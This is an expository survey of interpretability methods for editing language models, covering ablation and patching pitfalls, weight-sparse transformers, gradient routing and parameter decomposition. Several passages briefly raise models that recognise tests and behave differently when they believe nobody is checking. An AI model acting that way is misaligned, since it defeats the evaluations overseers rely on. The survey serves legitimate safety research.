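A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers replace the parts outside it with zeros, averages or activations from another input. Ahmad and colleagues show why these methods can give different scores. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Let λ be a scale on which the true value is 1, the midpoint is 0 and the false value is −1. Setting the neuron to zero then puts it at λ = −2, past the value for "false". For another pair of statements, with activations of 3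 and 2, zero is at λ = −5. The same ablation therefore removes a different amount of signal from each pair, and researchers don't choose how much.

Rescaling adds to the problem because removing a head can amplify what remains in the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where it had mattered most. The final rescaling amplified the remaining stream on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its activation from another input, on 99% when they used an average, and on all of them when they used zero. Zeroing a different head could raise the correct token's score even when that head had been raising it.

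A sensible precaution is to repeat the test with several kinds of ablation and trust only the parts of the circuit that keep appearing. Even then, most circuits are too large to check fully. A computer can test all 8,192 possible subsets of a circuit with 13 connections, but not the 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets of a circuit with 400.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tries to change the model so that its circuits are small enough to check. The method repeatedly removes the least important connections from a circuit and trains a small set of added weights so that what remains reproduces the original model's predictions. It undoes a cut if performance falls too far. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best standard method in 30 of 32 combinations of model and task, by a factor of 8 on average. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the new circuit used 24 heads, and earlier researchers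 had described roles for 17 of them. A comparable circuit in the unchanged model needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no described role.

Nineteen of the small circuits could be tested exhaustively, and 11 of those had no removable connection. The small circuits are useful for editing the retrained model. They are less useful for editing the original, because the retraining can move a behaviour to different components, and the smaller circuit may leave out backups that would defeat an edit to the original.

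### An intervention can use the wrong pathway

Patching seems to give direct evidence about causes, but Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can mislead when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Suppose a layer has three neurons and computes (x, 0, x) from an input x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it always equals x. The first neuron doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero.

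Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores x along the direction (1, 1, 0). The activations are (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. Patching that direction from the second input into the first adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the researcher predicted.

But the third neuron, which normally determines the output, hasn't changed. The patch used information from a neuron that has no effect on the output to activate one that is never active in normal use. Patching along (0, 1, 0) alone, without the first of these neurons, shows this. Nothing happens, because the second neuron is zero for both inputs. If the network normally used the original patch direction, removing the part that doesn't affect later layers would have made no difference.

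An edit based on this mistake can still succeed on its target. Deleting the direction (1, 1, 0) turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), so the output becomes zero, as if x had been erased. But any other part of the network that reads the third neuron still gets the old value. The model would then give the edited answer to one question and use the original fact in another, as edited language models do on multi-step questions.

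Makelov and colleagues found such cases in the name task and in factual recall. They also linked these cases to rank-one fact editing. That link may help explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits could succeed in layers where a fact didn't seem to be stored.

Ahmad and colleagues note that the claim is contested. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others argued that some sensible explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply gives a good reason not to reject every direction that has a part later layers ignore. But an editor can still be misled, because the three-neuron example involves no training and leads to the wrong conclusion about where x is stored. Checking several consequences of an edit is a reasonable safeguard whichever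 side is right about the definition.

### Most of the computation is still untraced

An editor can plan only for the parts of a computation that someone has found. Lindsey and colleagues found their tracing satisfying on about a quarter of prompts, and even there it shows only part of the mechanism. For example, it takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends to one word and not another.

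Features can also be less informative than their labels suggest. Patrawala and colleagues cite an earlier study of sparse autoencoders in which a language model rated over half of the active features as irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. They suggest that a layer may activate several candidate features, some of which the next layer removes. An editor could therefore strengthen a feature that the model would otherwise have removed.

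Better searches fill some gaps. When Gong and colleagues added the heads they had found to the standard name circuit, their measure of what the circuit left out fell from 0.47 to 0.24. A substantial part was still missing, even though this is one of the most thoroughly studied circuits in any language model. The gaps are probably much larger for behaviours that people have studied only briefly.

### Is this a reason to aim lower?

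Researchers disagree about what to conclude from these results. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Under its new approach, which it called "pragmatic" interpretability, the team would start with a safety problem, try the simplest method that might solve it, and measure progress on tasks with checkable results. Earlier that year, it had found that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests, although probes require much less insight into the model. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, fits this approach well because it answers a practical question without a full account of the mechanism.

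Others think the ambitious aim is still realistic. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits, partly by training networks whose circuits are easier to find. Recent editing results give this view some support. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) removed and swapped memorised completions in a small transformer with almost no side effects, though they warn that their method may miss redundant mechanisms.

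Some causes of failed edits are harder to fix than others. Self-repair looks like an engineering problem, since methods already exist to find backups and predict which units will respond. Overlap is harder, because when features share too few dimensions, no fixed matrix can remove one and spare all the rest. There may always be several algorithms that fit a network, but this matters less, because an editor only needs one that correctly predicts what the edit will do.

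For most edits people want to make today, the pragmatic approach is probably the better choice. Every remedy so far requires testing the edited network, and if a simpler edit passes the same tests, a circuit diagram adds little. The case for deeper understanding is strongest when tests are unreliable. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, good results after an edit don't show how the model will act when it believes nobody is checking.

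## Can networks be trained or decomposed so that their parts are easier to edit?

Ordinary training rewards a network only for its predictions and does nothing to keep the weights for different behaviours separate. Some researchers have changed the training so that networks develop more separate parts. Others try to write an existing network's weights as a sum of simple pieces, each with its own job. Both approaches have made circuits easier to read, but only a few experiments have tested whether they also make edits more specific.

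### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero. For example, a matrix with the entries 0.9, −0.2, 0.05 and −0.4 that could keep two would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4. Gradient descent still computes updates for the zeros, so a connection can come back if it proves useful. All the weights can be nonzero at the start of training, and the number allowed gradually falls. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

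A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept thinly over the residual stream, which should reduce superposition. To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, and pruned the model to a fixed level of performance on each. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance. This is promising for editing, because in ordinary models backup components can compensate for such a removal.

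One of these circuits closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (single neurons, or single dimensions that a part of the model reads or writes) and nine connections, and it works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark.
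3. The head copies the second neuron's output from there. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

If the head scores the opening mark at 8 and each of 20 other tokens at 0, the opening mark gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 20), or about 99%, of the attention. The head therefore copies the mark's value almost undiluted.

This explanation suggests that a very small edit, reversing the sign of what the head copies, should make the model close double-quoted strings with single quotes and single-quoted strings with double quotes. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. An editor could realistically check the other 32 for side effects, whereas a neuron in a dense model connects to every dimension of the residual stream. Some of the nodes also respond to other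 things in ordinary code, so the edit might change more than the quote marks.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues found that similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists.

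Predicting mistakes on new inputs is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit. But each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day of one researcher's work to interpret. The bracket circuit is also much less isolated than the quotation mark circuit, since its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in the dense model Pythia-70M. However, the same weight can do different things in different circuits, so someone editing it would still need to check every circuit that uses it.

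### The cost of sparsity, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes its predictions worse. Widening a model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both its predictions and its interpretability. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

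They therefore tried to use a sparse model to edit a dense one. They trained the two side by side, with a bridge before every attention and MLP part. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. Training rewarded accurate translation. They also trained the sparse model so that a run that switched between the two models at a bridge would give the same predictions as the dense model alone.

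An editor can then clamp a readable node in the sparse model to a chosen value, use the decoder to translate that change into a vector, and add the vector to the dense model's activations.

Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. In one test, they used a prompt containing a double-quoted string and set the quote-type node to its value for a single-quoted string, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The other test involved Python syntax, which needs a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". Changing the node that tracks this difference made a colon more likely after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

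Both edits worked in the predicted direction, which is encouraging, but they are steering vectors and leave the dense model's weights unchanged. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. Two hand-picked examples are not enough to establish that these features are better for editing than those of an ordinary autoencoder.

Gao and colleagues propose, as a next step, training a bridged model on a narrow subject such as deception or refusal. This would take less compute than covering everything a dense model does, and it seems a more realistic use of the method than trying to explain a whole frontier model.

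### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

In sparse training, the optimiser still determines which neurons handle quotation marks. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the person training the network choose instead. They label some of the training data and reserve some neurons for it. When the network trains on labelled text, a mask multiplies the gradient at each neuron in the chosen layers by 1 if the neuron is reserved and by 0 if it isn't. For example, if a training step would change one weight by 0.3 and another by 0.2, and only the second belongs to a reserved neuron, the changes become 0 and 0.2. The mask only affects learning, so all the neurons still contribute to the predictions.

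After training, one can delete the reserved neurons to remove what they learned. The neurons to delete are already known, so nobody has to search for the circuit first.

Cloud and colleagues tested this by training a 28-million-weight model on children's stories and trying to remove its ability to predict those that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They compared gradient routing with leaving those stories out of training, and with RMU, a method that corrupts an already trained model's representations of unwanted text. When every forest story had a label, the ability was hardest to restore by retraining if the stories had been left out. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU, after allowing for its general loss of performance. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat both.

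They attribute this last result to an effect they call absorption. The reserved neurons learn features that also help predict unlabelled forest stories. The model then makes smaller errors on these stories, so training does less to push the other neurons toward learning the same features.

Absorption also makes it harder to control how much an edit removes. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's residual stream. Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California, but the dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which nobody had routed there.

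Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The model's prediction error rose by 1.69 on texts relevant to biological weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone was not specific to the hazardous texts. They then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, and on two of the hazardous texts to see whether the knowledge would come back. Afterward, the error was still 0.18 higher than at the start on hazardous texts, compared with 0.03 on web text. The damage was therefore greater on hazardous texts only after further training by gradient descent.

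*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to avoid this damage by setting the reserved weights to zero when its model trains on ordinary text, so the rest of the model has to learn to work without them. It also masks weight gradients instead of activation gradients, because the original mask disturbs learning elsewhere and still lets some unwanted knowledge into other weights.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to knowledge that a model already has. It uses mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many separate MLPs called experts. The method trains only a removable set of experts on hazardous text, and trains the original experts on general text with the removable ones switched off. The original experts' hazardous knowledge should fade because they are no longer trained on hazardous text.

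Someone has to decide what to separate before any of this training begins. That is reasonable for virology, but the training doesn't help with a bias that nobody notices until the model is in use.

### Concentrating a behaviour that already exists

Senthil Kumar's Circuit Condensation works on a model that has already been trained, one behaviour at a time. It prunes a circuit and trains a small set of added weights to make up for each cut. The models tested range from GPT-2 Small, with 2,041 connections between attention heads and MLP layers, to a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and 43,993 connections. Each round starts by cutting the 30% of the remaining connections that seem to matter least. If accuracy on the task falls by more than five percentage points, or perplexity on other text rises by more than 5%, the method makes a smaller cut instead.

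Without the added weights, the same search found larger circuits in 29 of 32 combinations of model and task. Compared with the best standard method, condensation made circuits about 18 times smaller for induction and for the task with Mary and John, but only 2.7 times smaller for completing Python documentation.

A smaller circuit gives an editor fewer parts to check, but backup parts outside it could still undo an edit. Senthil Kumar presents the method as a way to find and check circuits, so its value for editing is still a plausible guess.

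### Writing the weights as a sum of simple components

Parameter decomposition leaves the network unchanged and looks for a better way to write its weights. Take the matrix W with rows (2, 3) and (1, −1), which turns the input (1, 1) into (5, 0). One can write it as

W = (5, 0)(0.5, 0.5)ᵀ + (−1, 2)(0.5, −0.5)ᵀ

Each term is a component that reads from one direction and writes to another. For the input (1, 1), the first component reads 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and writes (5, 0), while the second reads 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and writes nothing. For (1, −1), only the second is active, and it writes (−1, 2).

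There are endless other ways to split W. For example, each component could hold one column, but then each input would need both components. If these are the only inputs that occur, the first split is better because each input needs just one component.

It is also easier to edit. Replacing the first component's output (5, 0) with (0, 5), for example, changes the response to (1, 1). The new matrix has rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (3.5, 1.5), and still maps (1, −1) to (−1, 2). ROME makes the same kind of change to a matrix, but it calculates where to make the change from a fact the editor supplies, whereas parameter decomposition is meant to find the pieces the network already uses.

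Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

where component c reads along V_c and writes along U_c, and Δ is whatever the components leave out. There can be more components than W has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. For each token, an auxiliary network estimates the importance g_c of every component, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). To test these estimates, the method weakens the components:

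W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

Each m_c can have any value from g_c to 1, and m_Δ any value from 0 to 1. A necessary component therefore stays at full strength, while the method can weaken or remove an unnecessary one. If the estimates are right, no permitted choice should change the model's predictions much. Training adjusts the components and the auxiliary network to minimise

L = β₁L_adv + β₂L_rand + β₃L_few + β₄L_freq + β₅L_Δ

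where the numbers β set how much each term counts:

- L_adv and L_rand measure how far the predictions move when W′ replaces W. For L_adv, an optimiser chooses the values m that do the most damage, and for L_rand they are random.
- L_few adds up g_cᵖ over all components, for some positive power p, and averages over tokens. It is small when few components matter for each token.
- L_freq penalises components that matter on many tokens.
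- L_Δ measures the size of Δ.

L_adv is there because two components can cancel each other out. If one adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an editor might conclude that neither matters. Deleting only one would then change the score by 3.

L_freq discourages using a single component for two unrelated jobs. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty for a component that is fully important on n tokens is n × log₂(1 + n). The penalty is 6 for one component used on three tokens, but 1 + 3.17 = 4.17 in total for two components used on one and two tokens respectively, so splitting the jobs between two components lowers it.

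### From toy models to a language model

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, came out in early 2025. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, so 100 components took as much memory as 100 copies of the network. Later that year, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these with the simple two-vector components and tested them with random ablations. The new method was less sensitive to its settings and could handle slightly larger models, though most of them were still toy models.

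Bushnaq and colleagues added the loss terms L_adv and L_freq and decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The method used 9,972 of the 38,912 components they allowed for, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Many components had a recognisable role, and some worked across several attention heads, which studies of individual heads can easily miss.

The decomposition is only approximate. With just the important components switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. A 20-step search for damaging combinations of "unimportant" components changed the predictions by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no change and setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67. A 160-step search changed them by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search, but 25 is a large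 change. Some components that look removable matter in combination, so an editor can't safely treat everything outside the circuit as irrelevant.

In one example, the model continues "The princess lost" with "her" at a probability of 0.59. Bushnaq and colleagues found six components that raised this to 0.90 when the others were off. They form two sensible pathways. One carries femaleness from "princess", and the other responds to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. But when an optimiser chose how far to weaken each of the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that could withstand this search fairly well needed 150 components. Many circuit studies accept a circuit if it works when everything else is off, so they could easily miss the other 144 components.

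### Edits with components

Goodfire, where several of these researchers work, describes an edit to the same model in its *Paper Summary*. The researchers found a component that recognises the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":(". They replaced the vector it writes with the one that makes the model output "o", and the model completed emoticons as shocked faces, as they intended. The edit required no further training and was the first approach they tried.

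The edit is a good example of writing a chosen change into the weights. So far, it is easier to understand than fine-tuning but not better, since it affected other text about as little as fine-tuning did and there was still a gap in performance.

Vigouroux and Sharkey report more detailed tests of specificity. Their method splits up only the weights that process chosen inputs and puts everything else in Δ. It still trains on ordinary text, with Δ switched on, so that its components interfere as little as possible with other inputs. Applying it to CSS, the language that styles web pages, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition of the same four-layer model. The resulting 1,638 components predicted CSS fairly well on their own but failed on other languages.

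Vigouroux and Sharkey's main editing experiment used a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, excluding token vectors. The model had memorised two common Python lines, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Some of the components the method found mattered for only one of these lines. Removing them erased that line's completion and changed predictions on other text by less than 0.01 on the scale described above. When they left ordinary text out of the decomposition, every component they found had heavy side effects, even though the components reproduced the two lines correctly.

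They also swapped the completions of a numpy component and a pandas component by exchanging the directions the components wrote and leaving the directions they read unchanged. The exchanged vectors had to be rescaled so that the outputs had the right strength. For example, if the numpy component reads a strength of 4 and the pandas component a strength of 2, the numpy component should write half the pandas vector, because 4 × ½ = 2. The edited models completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in the middle of real code. On most other tokens their predictions changed by less than 0.1, even where the original model wrote "np" or "pd" for another reason.

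The swap is stronger evidence than the deletion because the decomposition was not trained to make swaps possible. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs of components in advance, one pair in an attention layer and one in an MLP layer, and tried no others, so the result is unlikely to come from searching for pairs that happened to work.

However, they acknowledge that these short, fixed sequences are easier targets than facts about the world. The method also appears to have missed some backup mechanisms for CSS, but to have found everything relevant to numpy and pandas.

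### Are the edits more specific?

The methods have reached very different sizes of model, and larger models have not meant better evidence about edits.

| Method | Largest model | Main cost | Evidence from edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse training and bridges | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a dense model | Two temporary edits to a small dense model |
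| Gradient routing | 0.7 billion weights | Planning before training, and worse predictions on other text | Removed more virology than other knowledge, but only after repair |
| Circuit Condensation | 4 billion weights | Extra training for each behaviour | Smaller circuits, with their value for editing untested |
| Full parameter decomposition | 67 million weights | Training thousands of components together | One edit with side effects similar to fine-tuning's |
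| Targeted parameter decomposition | 85 million weights, plus token vectors | A new decomposition for each subject | Two completions erased or swapped, with very small side effects |

Gradient routing is the knowledge-removal method with the best direct comparison to an ordinary network. It beat RMU when labels were incomplete and roughly matched it when they were complete, though it made the model worse at other stories. Targeted decomposition has the most convincing results for changing what a model does, but Vigouroux and Sharkey compared it only with a cruder decomposition. ROME or careful fine-tuning might swap "np" and "pd" just as cleanly.

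In May 2026, the team behind the full decomposition wrote in a post narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) that their approach was more or less ready for models people care about. That seems optimistic, since Vigouroux and Sharkey expect a full decomposition of a frontier model to require several orders of magnitude more scale, with no known answers to check the result against. According to an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would also struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token, and more computation may not fix this. The method might therefore help least with editing very general behaviours.

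Targeted decomposition seems more promising for editing because it works on existing models and doesn't require explaining all of their weights. The obvious next test is to use it to insert the same false facts that ROME inserted, then ask the edited models questions that depend on those facts.
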